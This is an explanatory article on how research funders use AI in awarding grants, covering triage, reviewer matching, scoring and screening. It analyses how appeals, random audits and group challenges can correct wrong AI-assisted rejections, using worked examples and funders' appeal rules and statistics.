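# Appeals and correction procedures for an AI system that allocates research money

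## How research money is awarded and where AI enters the decision

Research funders are the public agencies and charities that pay for scientific and scholarly work. Most award money through competitions, in which the funder publishes a call, researchers apply, experts judge the applications, and the funder pays for the best ones until the budget runs out. Over the past few years, funders have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) at several points in this process, from finding expert reviewers to rejecting applications. AI systems make mistakes, as human reviewers do, and someone has to notice and correct them. An appeal is a request by an affected person or institution for someone with the power to change a decision to examine it again. Correction is broader and covers any change that undoes an error, whether an appeal, an audit or the funder itself revealed the error.

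How hard an error is to correct depends a good deal on whether a person stood between the AI system and the outcome. Almeida (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, separates AI that informs a decision from AI that determines one. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when one's own judgement or the evidence should have led one to reject it. If an official approves every output without reading it, the AI system is in effect determining the decision.

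### One competition from call to award

Suppose a chemist applies for a three-year grant to pay herself and two assistants. The funder's staff first check her eligibility: whether she met the deadline, attached the right forms and works at an institution that may hold the money. These checks mostly follow fixed rules, and Almeida sees clear value in using AI for them. Almeida's essay uses the term "interpretative compliance" for the grey zone between eligibility and merit, which would include whether the chemist's project fits the theme of the call. A program can reliably compare two dates, but deciding whether a project fits a theme takes judgement, and an applicant rejected on that ground has much more to argue about.

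According to the inventory in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has been developing a tool that searches past proposals for ones that resemble a new submission. Staff can use the results when considering whether to return an unrevised resubmission without review. The tool is advisory, and NSF still listed it as not yet deployed in December 2025.

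The next step may be triage, an early sorting in which the funder rejects some applications before full expert review. Triage need not involve AI. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder) is testing a version in which its own staff do the sorting. When AI does the sorting, human involvement varies. At the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, two people check the applications that the algorithms mark as weak and can override the system's recommendations, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. CRANE, which ran a cybersecurity call with UKRI money, had no such check. An AI system rejected half of the applications before any person had read them, as Times Higher Education reported in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

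If the chemist gets through, the funder sends her application to experts in her field. Finding them is tedious, and several funders use software for part of the work. The Russian Science Foundation says its program picks 50 to 100 candidates and removes anyone who already has a full load of reviews, works at the applicant's institution or has a competing application. It ranks the rest by how closely their interests match the project and how busy they are, then sends invitations. Panel chairs, who had assigned about 250,000 reviews in the foundation's first six years, can still choose reviewers by hand.

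The program decides which experts receive an invitation, not who receives money, but its choices still matter. In *Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook that grew out of work with 13 funders, Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025) warn that automatic matching may favour experts from more common disciplines because the training data contain more about them.

AI can also score the application itself. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six language models mark 2,267 applications to two UK research councils and compared the marks with those of the original reviewers and panel members. The study measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two judges rank the applications identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The best model averaged 0.19 with an individual reviewer, while human reviewers averaged 0.24 with one another. The gap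 was much wider at the panel stage, where the correlation was 0.14 between the model and a panellist and 0.38 between panellists. Yusuf concludes that such scores are too weak to replace experts on the final panel but might replace one reviewer or help to find the weakest proposals. All six were fairly small models with openly available weights, so the strongest commercial systems may well do better.

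Reviewers sometimes use AI on their own initiative. DORA's *Navigating AI in funding* (2026) reports that most funders forbid reviewers to enter any part of an application into an AI system, chiefly to protect confidentiality. When a Polish company complained about its failed bid for EU innovation money, the responsible agency found that some evaluators had used AI to edit their reviews and look up background information, according to a letter from the European Ombudsman. The European Ombudsman (2026) has since opened an inquiry into whether the safeguards are adequate. In such cases, the funder may not know that reviewers used AI until someone complains.

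A panel then compares the reviews and ranks the applications. A language model could summarise the reviews for panellists, and NSF is developing a tool to summarise long internal documents. The summary would only be advisory, but a panellist who relies on it may never see what it left out. The funder awards grants in ranked order until the money runs out, at a cutoff called the funding line. Many good applications fall below this line. According to the European Research Council's *Annual report ERC activities achievements 2025* (2026), 40% of top-rated applications go unfunded.

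The chemist may face another check even if the proposal is above the line. A US Department of Transportation official has described AI tools that search lead researchers' backgrounds for Chinese or Russian ties once their proposals are shortlisted, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links*. It is unclear from the article how much weight officials give the result.

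Screening can also continue after the award. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ordered its institutes in staff guidance (NIH, 2025) to run a "computational text analysis tool" over every application due for an award and every running grant, looking for terms that might signal a poor fit with the agency's priorities. Awards with no flagged terms proceed as usual, but staff must review a flagged project by hand, renegotiate it or, if that fails, terminate it. The tool may be little more than a word search, so it counts as AI only in a loose sense. Its role is formally advisory, but a flag can start a process that ends a grant. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH updates grant policies* describes award terms that let NIH terminate a grant that no longer serves agency priorities. US officials went further with humanities grants, using ChatGPT to help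 choose which ones to cancel, and a court later restored them.

No funder appears to have let an AI system handle the whole allocation, from first check to final award. CRANE comes closest, but only at triage. Newman-Griffis and colleagues found that, as of mid-2025, funders selecting projects used AI mostly to prepare and support peer review, and they deny that their handbook advocates automated funding decisions. UKRI has announced a trial of AI assessment on past applications, and Estonia's research council plans its own test. Public records may omit some systems. The Vanguard USA notes that the Transportation Department's screening tool is missing from the department's published list of AI uses.

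### Why funders turn to AI

The plainest reason for using AI in funding decisions is the growing number of applications. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which works with funders to study funding systems, gathered application numbers from 12 funders in six countries. Compared with 2022, the total was 17% higher in 2024 and 57% higher in 2025, RoRI reports in *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* Growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Proposals to another EU scheme, EIC Transition, rose from 257 in 2023 to 611 in 2025, according to SwissCore's *Impact of the use of LLMs in proposal writing*.

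If the number of awards stays the same, a 57% rise in applications cuts a success rate of one in five to roughly one in eight. Reviewing work rises by the same proportion, and experts already turn down many of the proposals funders send them. At the Russian Science Foundation, about 40% of invitations were unsuccessful when panel chairs sent them by hand. China's main funder of natural science handles over 300,000 proposals a year with 70,000 outside reviewers, according to DORA's *National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC)*. Even one review per proposal would mean an average of more than four per reviewer. Some funders have lowered their review requirements, and NSF planned to cut its minimum to two reviews per full proposal from December 2025. UKRI also wants to reduce its processing times by at least half by 2031.

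Applicants' own use of AI probably explains part of the growth. Geraint Rees, who wrote the RoRI analysis with James Wilsdon, is quoted in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* as arguing that once AI agents can write and submit a proposal unaided, the cost of producing another falls to zero. He and Wilsdon accept that they cannot yet attribute the rise to AI. Tighter finances may also contribute. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, points out that they have left fewer opportunities in some areas and put researchers under more pressure to win certain grants.

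Application quality has risen along with volume, and the rise in quality may matter more for triage. *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the share of applications below the threshold for further consideration fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. Where that pattern holds, a triage that removes half the field must reject many applications that would have passed the old threshold. The system then has to choose among decent proposals, which is much harder than rejecting hopeless ones.

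### Four kinds of error

A breach of procedure happens when the funder or a reviewer breaks the rules of the competition. *The Potential for Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Funding Research* (Al-Ibrahim, 2024) describes a case from 2017, when NIH announced that it would review several applications again because reviewers had violated confidentiality. A reviewer also breaches procedure by entering an application into a chatbot against the funder's rules, as does a funder that promises expert review but lets software reject the application. An appeal body can establish such a breach without judging the science.

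A mistake of fact is a reviewer's or system's false assumption about the application or the applicant. A reviewer may overlook the chemist's pilot data, or a background check may mistake her for someone with the same name. Documents can usually settle the matter, as long as the applicant learns what the assumption was.

Poor judgement of merit is harder to prove. The appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation complained in September 2026 that one evaluator's very low mark could sink a project that two others had rated highly, as in 5, 5 and 2, according to Srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte*. The third evaluator may have been careless, or may have been the only one to spot a flaw. Yusuf's figure of 0.24 for agreement between human reviewers suggests that honest experts often differ, which leaves no firm standard for calling a machine's score wrong.

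The useful definition of a wrong rejection is therefore the rejection of an application that the funder's own full review would have funded, or a rejection that broke the funder's rules.

Unlawful discrimination means treating applicants worse because of a legally protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. An AI system can do this without being instructed to. Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that a model trained on past awards may repeat and even amplify their biases. A single rejection letter will rarely reveal discrimination. Detecting it requires comparing outcomes across many applicants, and only the funder holds those data.

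One decision can contain several of these errors, and AI changes how they spread. When one system assesses every application, it repeats the same mistake in every similar case, so its errors are more correlated than those of many human reviewers. For example, Newman-Griffis and colleagues expect models that learn from earlier projects to work poorly on radically new ideas, so all the applicants with such ideas could be disadvantaged at once. But a funder that finds a correlated error can look for all the affected applicants together.

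### Why a grant is unlike a benefit or a loan

Governments have more experience with automated decisions on welfare benefits, and banks with those on loans, but their lessons apply only partly to research funding. A person who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is generally entitled to it, and when an official corrects a wrongful refusal, no other claimant loses the benefit. A bank that wrongly turned down a sound borrower can usually make one more loan.

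Nobody is entitled to a grant, and an applicant may meet every published criterion, earn excellent marks and still fall below the funding line. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, received almost 149,000 eligible applications between 2021 and 2025, of which 14% succeeded, according to BayFOR's *Horizon Europe 2025*. When the budget is fixed, moving one applicant above the line pushes another below it unless the funder finds extra money.

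This makes errors awkward to correct. Even if the chemist proves there was an error, she may not have won without it, since her corrected score may still be too low. An error in a rival's favour harms her as much as an error against her, but she has no access to the rival's file. Once the funder has signed the other awards, it has to pay for a late one from a reserve or from next year's budget. Terminations are different because the holder already has an award, with terms she can point to and perhaps staff on the payroll, and nobody has to rank her against other applicants to decide whether the cancellation was proper.

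### Detection, appeal and remedy

Correcting a wrong decision takes three steps, and each can fail even when the others work. The first is detection, which means someone must find out that the decision was wrong. An applicant who fails at triage has no expert reviews to inspect. Even insiders can lack the information they need. Government Executive (2026) reported that NIH staff had not received a list of the words that the text-analysis tool looks for and had begun to compile their own. A funder can look for errors without depending on complaints by running a random audit, in which a random sample of the system's decisions gets full expert review.

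An appeal needs an appeal authority, a person or body with power to hear the case and order a remedy. The applicant must also know the reasons for the decision in order to argue against them. ERR News' *Prorector* reports that Mari Moora, vice-rector for research at the University of Tartu, raised this problem about the Estonian plan, asking how anyone could meaningfully challenge a funding decision that an AI output had influenced. Contestability is the degree to which a decision system lets affected people challenge its outputs and get them changed.

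A successful appeal leads to a remedy, such as a new review, a late award or the restoration of a cancelled grant. An authority may agree with the chemist entirely but have no money to give her. Funders can also offer the equivalent of a remedy without waiting for an appeal to succeed. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE announced after a backlash that it would reassess every application in its call. Such a reassessment can correct wrong rejections before anyone has shown which rejections were wrong.

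## What an appeal can and cannot correct: the theory

A funder that can reassess a whole call on its own initiative, as CRANE promised to do, still has a reason to allow appeals. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, gave the reason for courts. Losing parties often know something about where a decision went wrong, and an appeals process uses that knowledge while the higher tribunal reviews only the cases that somebody brings. The chemist knows that her pilot data are on page nine. If the funder lets her point this out, it does not have to search every rejected application for missed data.

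This argument depends on applicants knowing about errors and coming forward, and AI triage puts both in doubt.

### What appeals are for

Correcting errors is the most obvious purpose of an appeal, but people disagree about whether it is the main one. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics, which had proposed contestability as a principle in its own right. Contributors broadly agreed that contestability should protect individuals, but some saw it as an end in itself and others as a means to fairness, accountability or autonomy. Most contributors were academics or companies, so their views may differ from those of the people most affected by AI decisions.

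Someone who values contestability for its own sake may want the chemist to have a hearing even if it changes nothing. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) connects this view to theories on which a procedure can wrong people even when it reaches the right result. On such a view, it matters that a person reads the chemist's objection and answers it. A second program might accurately confirm the rejection within a minute, but that would not show her the same respect.

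Appeals also make a funder account for its decisions to someone outside the original process. The practical test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is whether affected people can see how to challenge a decision, get a quick and impartial review, and receive an explanation and remedy that fit the organisation's published terms.

The prospect of an appeal may improve decisions before anyone brings one. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that adjudicators who foresee an appeal will decide better in order to avoid it, so the process can help even when few people use it. An AI system has no reputation to protect, so in grant triage this incentive applies to the staff who choose the system, set its thresholds and check its output. The incentive is weak if they expect few appeals. The prospect of an appeal could even make decisions worse, since a checker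 who trusts the appeals process to catch mistakes may look less closely at the first decision.

A complaint about one decision can reveal a fault in the whole system, and Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that finding such faults can save money in the long run. But someone has to collect the complaints and look for patterns. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends periodic reviews of recurring issues and public statements on how appeals have changed policy.

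These purposes call for different procedures. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to system-wide regulation. It sorts possible versions of that right along two axes, one from precise rules to open standards and the other from procedural rights to substantive ones. For a funder, a precise procedural rule might be that a person will read any application rejected at triage if the applicant asks within 30 days. An open substantive standard might be that no application may fail for an unreasonable reason. The 30-day rule is easy to use and check, but an official could comply by skimming the application and confirming the rejection. The standard is closer to the chemist's complaint, but she and the funder could argue for months about what counts as unreasonable.

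### Why an explanation alone corrects nothing

Proposals for making AI decisions contestable often start with explanations. Lyons and colleagues found that contributors to the Australian consultation saw explanation as necessary, but as one step among several. Applicants have to know that there was a decision and that they can contest it. They then need an explanation to judge whether it is worth contesting, a route to a review, the review itself, and a new decision. Even a flawless explanation of why the AI system rejected the chemist's application would not by itself reverse the rejection.

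*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that common explanation methods also reveal little about whether a decision is correct. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The chemist might learn that she would have passed with two more publications. That may help her next time, but it doesn't show whether two more publications should have mattered. The paper separates contestability from "recourse", in which a person accepts the decision as correct and wants to know what to change. A funder that answers every complaint with advice on resubmission gives applicants recourse when they asked for a correction.

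The explanation may also be false. As Metikoš and van Domselaar describe, many methods probe the model from outside without examining its internal workings. LIME, a well-known example, changes the input slightly, measures how the output changes, and builds a simple model that imitates the original around that one case. Several contradictory explanations can fit the same model. If the chemist receives a plausible but wrong one, she may devote her whole appeal to disputing a factor that barely affected her score. Similarly, when a language model writes its own reasons for a rejection, those reasons may not be what produced the score. Funders could choose simpler models whose workings people can read directly, though these are sometimes less accurate.

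*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision, and defines contestability by the lower standard. That standard suits AI triage because an applicant who has no expert reviews and cannot inspect the system can rarely prove that she should have passed. She may still be able to point to a serious possibility of error, such as a stated reason that contradicts the text of her application. The funder holds most of the evidence that would settle the matter, so it makes sense for the funder to investigate further.

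Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argues for "contestability by design", in which the means of contesting a decision should be a requirement at each stage of an AI system's life, starting before it makes any decisions. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Almada's minimum requirement, that users and third parties can "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision". From the first day, a funder therefore has to store the version of the model, the text it received and the threshold in force at the time, or an appeal authority will be unable to reconstruct what happened. The person who intervenes also needs the power to change the result and access to more than the AI system's own summary.

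Almada argues that it is unclear whether the right to human intervention should cover only decisions with no human involvement, or every decision that automated processing effectively shapes. Under the narrower reading, the chemist would not have this right if an official had approved the system's recommendation out of habit. Almada also points out that the people who intervene may have biases of their own, so human review can make a decision worse.

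### How many wrong rejections appeals recover

A simple formula gives the share of wrong rejections that an appeals process recovers:

**share recovered = chance that a wrongly rejected applicant appeals × chance that such an appeal succeeds**

In an invented example, an AI system rejects 500 applications, 25 of them wrongly. If 10% of those 25 applicants appeal and 60% of their appeals succeed, the process reverses 25 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 1.5 wrong rejections on average, or 6% of them. If the applicants act independently, there is about a one-in-five chance that it reverses none.

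The share of wrong rejections that appeals correct is the product of the two chances, so it cannot exceed the smaller one. Even if every sound appeal succeeded, appeals would correct only 2.5 of the 25 wrong rejections. If 60% of sound appeals succeeded, 83% of wrongly rejected applicants would have to appeal to correct half of the wrong rejections.

There are many reasons why people might not appeal. *Designing for Contestation*, by Lyons and colleagues, cites Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, in which 230 had appealed against content moderation decisions and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who hadn't appealed said they did not know how or did not expect a response. Researchers are probably better than most people at finding the right form, but they may prefer to spend the time on their next application, or worry about annoying a funder they will need again.

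The chance of success in the formula differs from the success rate that a funder would publish, because rightly rejected applicants appeal too. Suppose 10% of all 500 applicants appeal and the appeal authority never upholds an unsound appeal. Of the 50 appeals, 2.5 are sound and the authority upholds 1.5, a success rate of 3%. The authority upholds most of the sound appeals it receives, and 25 rejections were wrong. A critic who concluded from the 3% rate that the authority rubber-stamps rejections would therefore be mistaken, as would a funder who claimed that only one or two rejections were wrong.

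Now suppose the funder audits a random sample of 100 of the 500 rejections, and its reviewers have the same 60% chance of recognising a wrong one. On average, the sample contains five wrong rejections and the reviewers find three. That is twice as many as the appeals recover, but the relative cost of the two depends on who appeals.

| Method (invented figures) | Full reviews | Wrong rejections found | Found per 100 reviews |
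|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals, if 10% of all rejected applicants appeal | 50 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Appeals, if 10% of the wrongly rejected and 2% of the rightly rejected appeal | 12 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Random audit of 100 rejections | 100 | 3 | 3 |

Shavell's argument holds when wrongly rejected applicants are much more likely to appeal than correctly rejected ones. If they are five times as likely, reviewers find about four times as many errors per appeal as per audited case. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, that advantage disappears. An AI triage system that gives no usable reasons brings the two rates closer together, because applicants have little way of telling whether it got their case wrong.

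Because the audit's sample is random, the funder can also use it to estimate how many applications the system wrongly rejected. Three errors found in 100 rejections suggest that reviewers would recognise 15 among all 500. Dividing 15 by the reviewers' 60% accuracy gives an estimate of 25 errors in total. The estimate would be rough with so few cases, and the funder would need a separate test to learn how accurate its reviewers are. The funder cannot make this estimate from appeals because appellants select themselves. A second audit could look for applications that the system wrongly let through, which nobody is likely to appeal.

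The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a US law blog, has similarly argued that actual testing and error rates should be a central part of due process for government decisions in general. It notes that standards of review make errors very difficult to correct on appeal in court. Lyons and colleagues cite a related finding by the AI Now Institute that governments had resisted oversight and reform by claiming that ordinary appeals were enough to correct any errors. In the example here, a funder that relied on ordinary appeals alone would leave 94% of its wrong rejections in place.

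### When one system repeats the same mistake

An AI system is prone to correlated errors, though the example so far has treated the 25 wrong rejections as independent. Metikoš and van Domselaar see the same risk in courts, where a fault in a tool that many judges use affects many litigants at once. They take this as a reason for stronger means of contesting the tool.

Suppose that 20 of the 25 wrong rejections have the same cause. Perhaps the system cannot read text inside tables, so it treats these applicants' methods as missing. If the funder handles appeals one at a time, it still recovers 1.5 applications on average. But it could treat the first successful appeal as evidence about the system and reopen every rejection in which the methods were in a table. The chance that at least one of the 20 applicants appeals and wins is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. If that one success leads the funder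 to correct all 20, the average recovery rises to about 14.5. The random audit does better still, with a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that someone works out the cause from a single case, that every reopened review reaches the right decision, and that the 20 applicants act independently. If all of them receive the same misleading explanation, perhaps none will appeal. Still, the gap between 1.5 and 14.5 is large enough to remain under considerably more pessimistic assumptions. This is a strong reason to reopen all similar rejections whenever an appeal reveals a fault in the system, whether or not the other applicants complained.

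To do this, the appeal authority has to record why the system went wrong as well as who won. The funder also needs a way to search its past decisions for the same problem. It should avoid settling appeals by running the same AI system again, since the system would probably repeat its mistake, and a second model with similar training data might repeat it too. Lyons and colleagues mention an Australian welfare-debt system that kept running after a tribunal had overturned individual debts over systemic faults.

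Some mistakes affect applications that share no feature the funder can search for. If a system scores unconventional ideas too low, the applications it wrongly rejects may have nothing obvious in common. The funder would then have to review a much wider set of rejections, or all of them.

Group challenges could also help. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) argues that harms such as discrimination are inherently collective, so people need coordinated ways to contest them, such as class actions. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for recognizing several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. In research funding, a learned society could bring a challenge on behalf of everyone in its field. It might find a pattern that no single applicant could see by comparing a few dozen rejection letters.

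### The case against generous appeals

Appeals cost money that a funder could spend on research. Metikoš and van Domselaar summarise an economic theory by the legal scholar Richard Posner, which holds that a procedure should minimise the sum of the harm from errors and the expense of running the procedure. If 10% of rejected applicants in the example appeal, the funder pays for about 33 full reviews per application recovered. Because a late award displaces another project, the gain from correcting an error is only the difference in value between the two projects. Sometimes that difference will be too small to justify the reviewers' time. The problem could get worse if applicants use AI to write appeals as easily as they now write applications.

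On the other hand, the AI triage has already spared the funder 500 full reviews, and giving 50 appeals a full review would use up a tenth of that saving. An appeal that exposes a repeated mistake is also worth much more than one that corrects a single decision. If there were too many appeals to handle, the funder could ask applicants to name a specific error, have a person quickly check the claim, and commission a full review only if it seems right.

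Appeals may also cause delay. Lyons and colleagues report that one contributor to the Australian consultation asked whether a flurry of objections would block decisions and cause hardship. In research, successful applicants may be unable to hire anyone until the results are final. The delay depends largely on when people can appeal. If they can appeal straight after triage, a successful appeal sends the application to expert review before the panel meets, and nobody has to give up an award. Appeals after the awards are harder to accommodate.

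Generous appeals may also mostly help applicants who already have advantages. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* notes that contesting a decision often takes legal, technical and organisational resources that many people lack. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for arrangements in which a select few get human attention while automated systems handle everyone else. Suppose 10 of the 25 wrongly rejected applicants work at universities with large research offices and have a 22% chance of appealing, while the other 15 have a 2% chance. The average chance of appealing is still 10%, and under the recovery formula the process still recovers 1.5 applications, but 88% of the recoveries go to the well-supported group.

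Restricting appeals might not make the process fairer, because well-connected applicants might still get a second look by making a phone call. Making appeals easier would be better, for example with a one-page form where applicants explain what the system got wrong. Random audits also help, because every rejected application has the same chance of being selected, however much support the applicant has.

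Near the funding line, there may be no right answer for an appeal to restore. Honest experts differ, so a second panel can reach a different result without either panel having made a mistake. Suppose any panel would fund a certain borderline application half the time. An applicant who accepts the first result has a 50% chance of a grant, while one who appeals a rejection to a fresh panel has a 75% chance, because the appeal gives them a second draw even though it corrects no error.

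This is a good reason to refuse a fresh judgement of merit near the line, but a much weaker reason to refuse appeals about procedure or fact, which usually have a right answer. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that people have a moral right to a correct decision in court, even if society loses by it. Nobody has a right to a grant, but applicants can reasonably claim a right to the competition that the funder advertised. If the funder promised the chemist expert review and software rejected her instead, it owes her that review, even though nobody can know the outcome in advance.

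A funder can also detect a pattern across decisions when it is uncertain whether any particular decision was wrong. Suppose an audit shows that an AI system rejects 70% of borderline chemistry applications and 40% of physics applications that experts rate equally highly. No single chemist could prove that her application should have passed, but the funder would still have good reason to look for the cause and to review all the rejected chemistry applications again.

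## Funders' appeal rules and how often appeals succeed

Most research funders already separate procedure from merit in appeals. Applicants can complain that a reviewer had a conflict of interest or never saw the whole application, but usually not that an expert misjudged the science. Funders wrote these rules for human reviewers, and the rules can produce odd results when a model supplies the judgement.

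### What the written rules allow

The *Appeals of Funding Decisions Policy* of Research Ireland, a national funder, sets out one of the stricter procedures. An applicant must first ask the programme manager to explain the rejection. She can then appeal in up to 300 words, with her university's endorsement, and a director who took no part in the original review decides the case. If the appeal fails, the university can take the case to the chief executive. The applicant has 30 days from the rejection notice to appeal, so a slow explanation leaves her less time to use it.

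Australia's Research Grants Services (RGS), which runs competitions for other public bodies, publishes detailed rules for its National Intelligence Discovery Grants. According to RGS's *Appeals process*, institutions can contest administrative matters, including a ruling that an application was ineligible, but not assessors' ratings or committee decisions. Applicants can also turn to outside bodies such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

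NIH's *2.4.2 Appeals of Initial Scientific Review* lists four grounds for appeal: reviewer bias, a conflict of interest, a lack of appropriate expertise in the review group, and a factual error that could have substantially changed the outcome. A difference of scientific opinion is not enough. The advisory council of the NIH institute concerned decides the appeal, which fails if the council does nothing.

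NSF is the exception. Under its *Chapter IV*, officials reconsider whether a review was fair and reasonable "both substantively and procedurally", so an applicant can argue that the reviewers got the science wrong. The official who hears the case can commission new reviews.

| Funder | Who may appeal | Deadline | Grounds | Who decides | What a successful appellant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
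| Research Ireland | Applicant, with the university's endorsement | 30 days from rejection | Procedure; factual error only in programmes where applicants cannot respond to reviews | A director new to the case, then the chief executive | Not specified |
| RGS (intelligence grants) | Institution | 30 days from notice of the outcome | Administrative process, including eligibility | Appeals committee | Not specified |
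| NIH | Applicant or institution, with the institution's agreement | 30 days after the second level of review | Bias, conflict of interest, missing expertise, serious factual error | Advisory council | New review of the unchanged application |
| NSF | Applicant, then the institution at the second stage | 90 days from rejection | Procedure and substance | Assistant Director, then Deputy Director | Possible reversal, with no guarantee of an award |

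In three of the four procedures, applicants cannot appeal without their institution. This requirement probably filters out some hopeless appeals, but it also blocks good ones when the university would rather stay on friendly terms with the funder. It could help with AI triage because a research office, like a learned society, sees many rejections at once.

The EU's rules resemble those of Research Ireland. The consultancy Technopolis Group (2026) studied the agency that runs the European Research Council's grants. Applicants can ask this agency to review a finding of ineligibility or a peer-review result, but cannot use the procedure to question the panel's scientific judgement.

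The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) is formally a private foundation but carries out government tasks. The SNSF explains that it must therefore evaluate applications fairly and without arbitrariness, and that the Federal Administrative Court hears appeals against its decisions. The other funders described here, including the Croatian Science Foundation with its appeals committee, rely at least at first on their own officials, committees or advisers.

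The position in Canada is less clear. openparliament.ca records an official telling Parliament, "I do not believe there is an appeal process", and inviting a colleague to correct the statement. This is weak evidence about the rules of the country's three granting councils. The official said the system allocates grants and does not act as a court, and cited peer review as one of the things that make it rigorous. If an AI system rejects an application before peer review, the applicant does not get that protection.

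The written rules are also weakest for early rejections. NSF does not reconsider proposals that it returned without review because they were late or broke its preparation requirements. According to NSF (2017), it returned 1,399 full proposals without review in 2016. About 590 of them were late, badly formatted, missing a required section or submitted with too little lead time, and today's rules would apparently bar NSF from reconsidering any of these. Research Ireland hears appeals on such grounds only if the applicant can show that the funder made the mistake.

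These exclusions are reasonable when a clerk checks a date, but less so when a program decides whether a document contains an adequate data plan, because the program may have misread the file. The rules also fit poorly with NSF's planned tool for spotting unrevised resubmissions. They do not expressly exclude applicants whose proposals NSF returns for that reason, but the test for returned proposals is whether the project was inappropriate for NSF, which does not address an applicant's claim that she had in fact rewritten her proposal.

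### When a model supplies the judgement

None of the four procedures in the table mentions AI. Funders will therefore have to decide whether a model's score counts as expert judgement, which most of them protect from appeal, or as part of the procedure, which applicants can challenge.

Research Ireland refuses to hear complaints about an expert reviewer's judgement, interpretation or level of understanding, citing its confidence in the experts it engages. That reason doesn't apply to a model, at least until the funder has shown that the model judges applications about as well as the experts do. If the funder bars challenges to the model's score anyway, the chemist cannot object to it because the rules treat it as an expert's opinion, even though no expert has read her application.

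An applicant might still be able to appeal if she finds a procedural fault. Research Ireland allows an appeal if reviewers received incomplete or inconsistent documents. If the AI system cannot read text inside tables, it has in effect assessed an incomplete application. Research Ireland and NSF also allow complaints that reviewers improperly relied on rumour. An applicant could make a similar complaint if a language model used information about her from its training data, although she would have trouble proving it.

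NIH's four grounds for appeal fit a model less well. Bias in a model usually shows up only across many applications, but an appeal concerns only one. A model has no conflict of interest in the usual sense, though the company that supplies it might. The ground on missing expertise concerns the members of a review group. The fourth ground, factual error, suits the chemist's overlooked pilot data very well if the system gives reasons she can compare with her application. If it gives only a score of 3.1, she has no statement of fact to correct.

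NSF's broader rule would let her argue that the score was unreasonable for the application she submitted. But the official starts from the record of the original review, and if that record were a single number, there would be little to reconsider. The power to commission new reviews would then matter more than rereading the old one.

A funder could solve much of this by keeping its ban on second-guessing human reviewers but letting applicants challenge the substance of any score an AI system produced. A qualified person would decide whether the score was reasonable. NSF has allowed challenges to substance for years, and its records don't show the flood of appeals that a funder might fear.

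### How often appeals succeed

Between 2006 and 2016, NSF received 330 requests for reconsideration at the first stage and reversed 18 rejections. Another 33 requests went on to the Deputy Director, who reversed two. NSF rejected about 399,000 proposals over the same period, so roughly one rejection in 1,200 led to a formal request and one in 20,000 was reversed. Earlier figures are similar. NSF's *Merit Review FY 1996* and its *Merit Review Report* for 1998 each record 53 requests and a handful of reversals.

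| Funder and period | Requests | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 1996 | 53 | 1 | 1.9% |
| NSF, 1998, first stage | 53 | 3 | 5.7% |
| NSF, 1998, second stage | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| NSF, 2006–2016, first stage | 330 | 18 | 5.5% |
| NSF, 2006–2016, second stage | 33 | 2 | 6.1% |
| European Research Council, 2021–2024 | 412 | 8 | 1.9% |

The European figures come from Technopolis Group, and the count for 2024 was still provisional. The word "upheld" can mislead anyone comparing such records, because in NSF's tables it means that the rejection stood, while EU agencies use it for complaints that succeeded. In the European count, "successful" could mean that a proposal won a second evaluation or that it won a grant. NSF's figures for reversals also don't show how many led to awards.

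NSF's broader grounds of appeal may partly explain its higher success rate, but its appellants differ too much from the European Research Council's for the comparison to settle this. European Research Council applicants appeal far more often, with requests for between 1% and 1.4% of proposals. NSF requires applicants to talk to a programme officer or division director first, which may satisfy or discourage some who would otherwise have gone further. If an official fixes a mistake informally at that stage, it doesn't appear in the statistics.

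There is stronger evidence that few people appeal to any funder, which limits what appeals can correct. Even if wrongly rejected applicants to the European Research Council were ten times as likely to appeal as applicants in general, appeals could correct at most about 14% of the wrong rejections. Under the same assumption, the maximum at NSF is below 1%.

If just 1% of NSF's 399,000 rejections were wrong, that would be about 4,000 errors, of which the 20 reversals corrected 0.5%. The true error rate is unknown and cannot be determined from appeal records.

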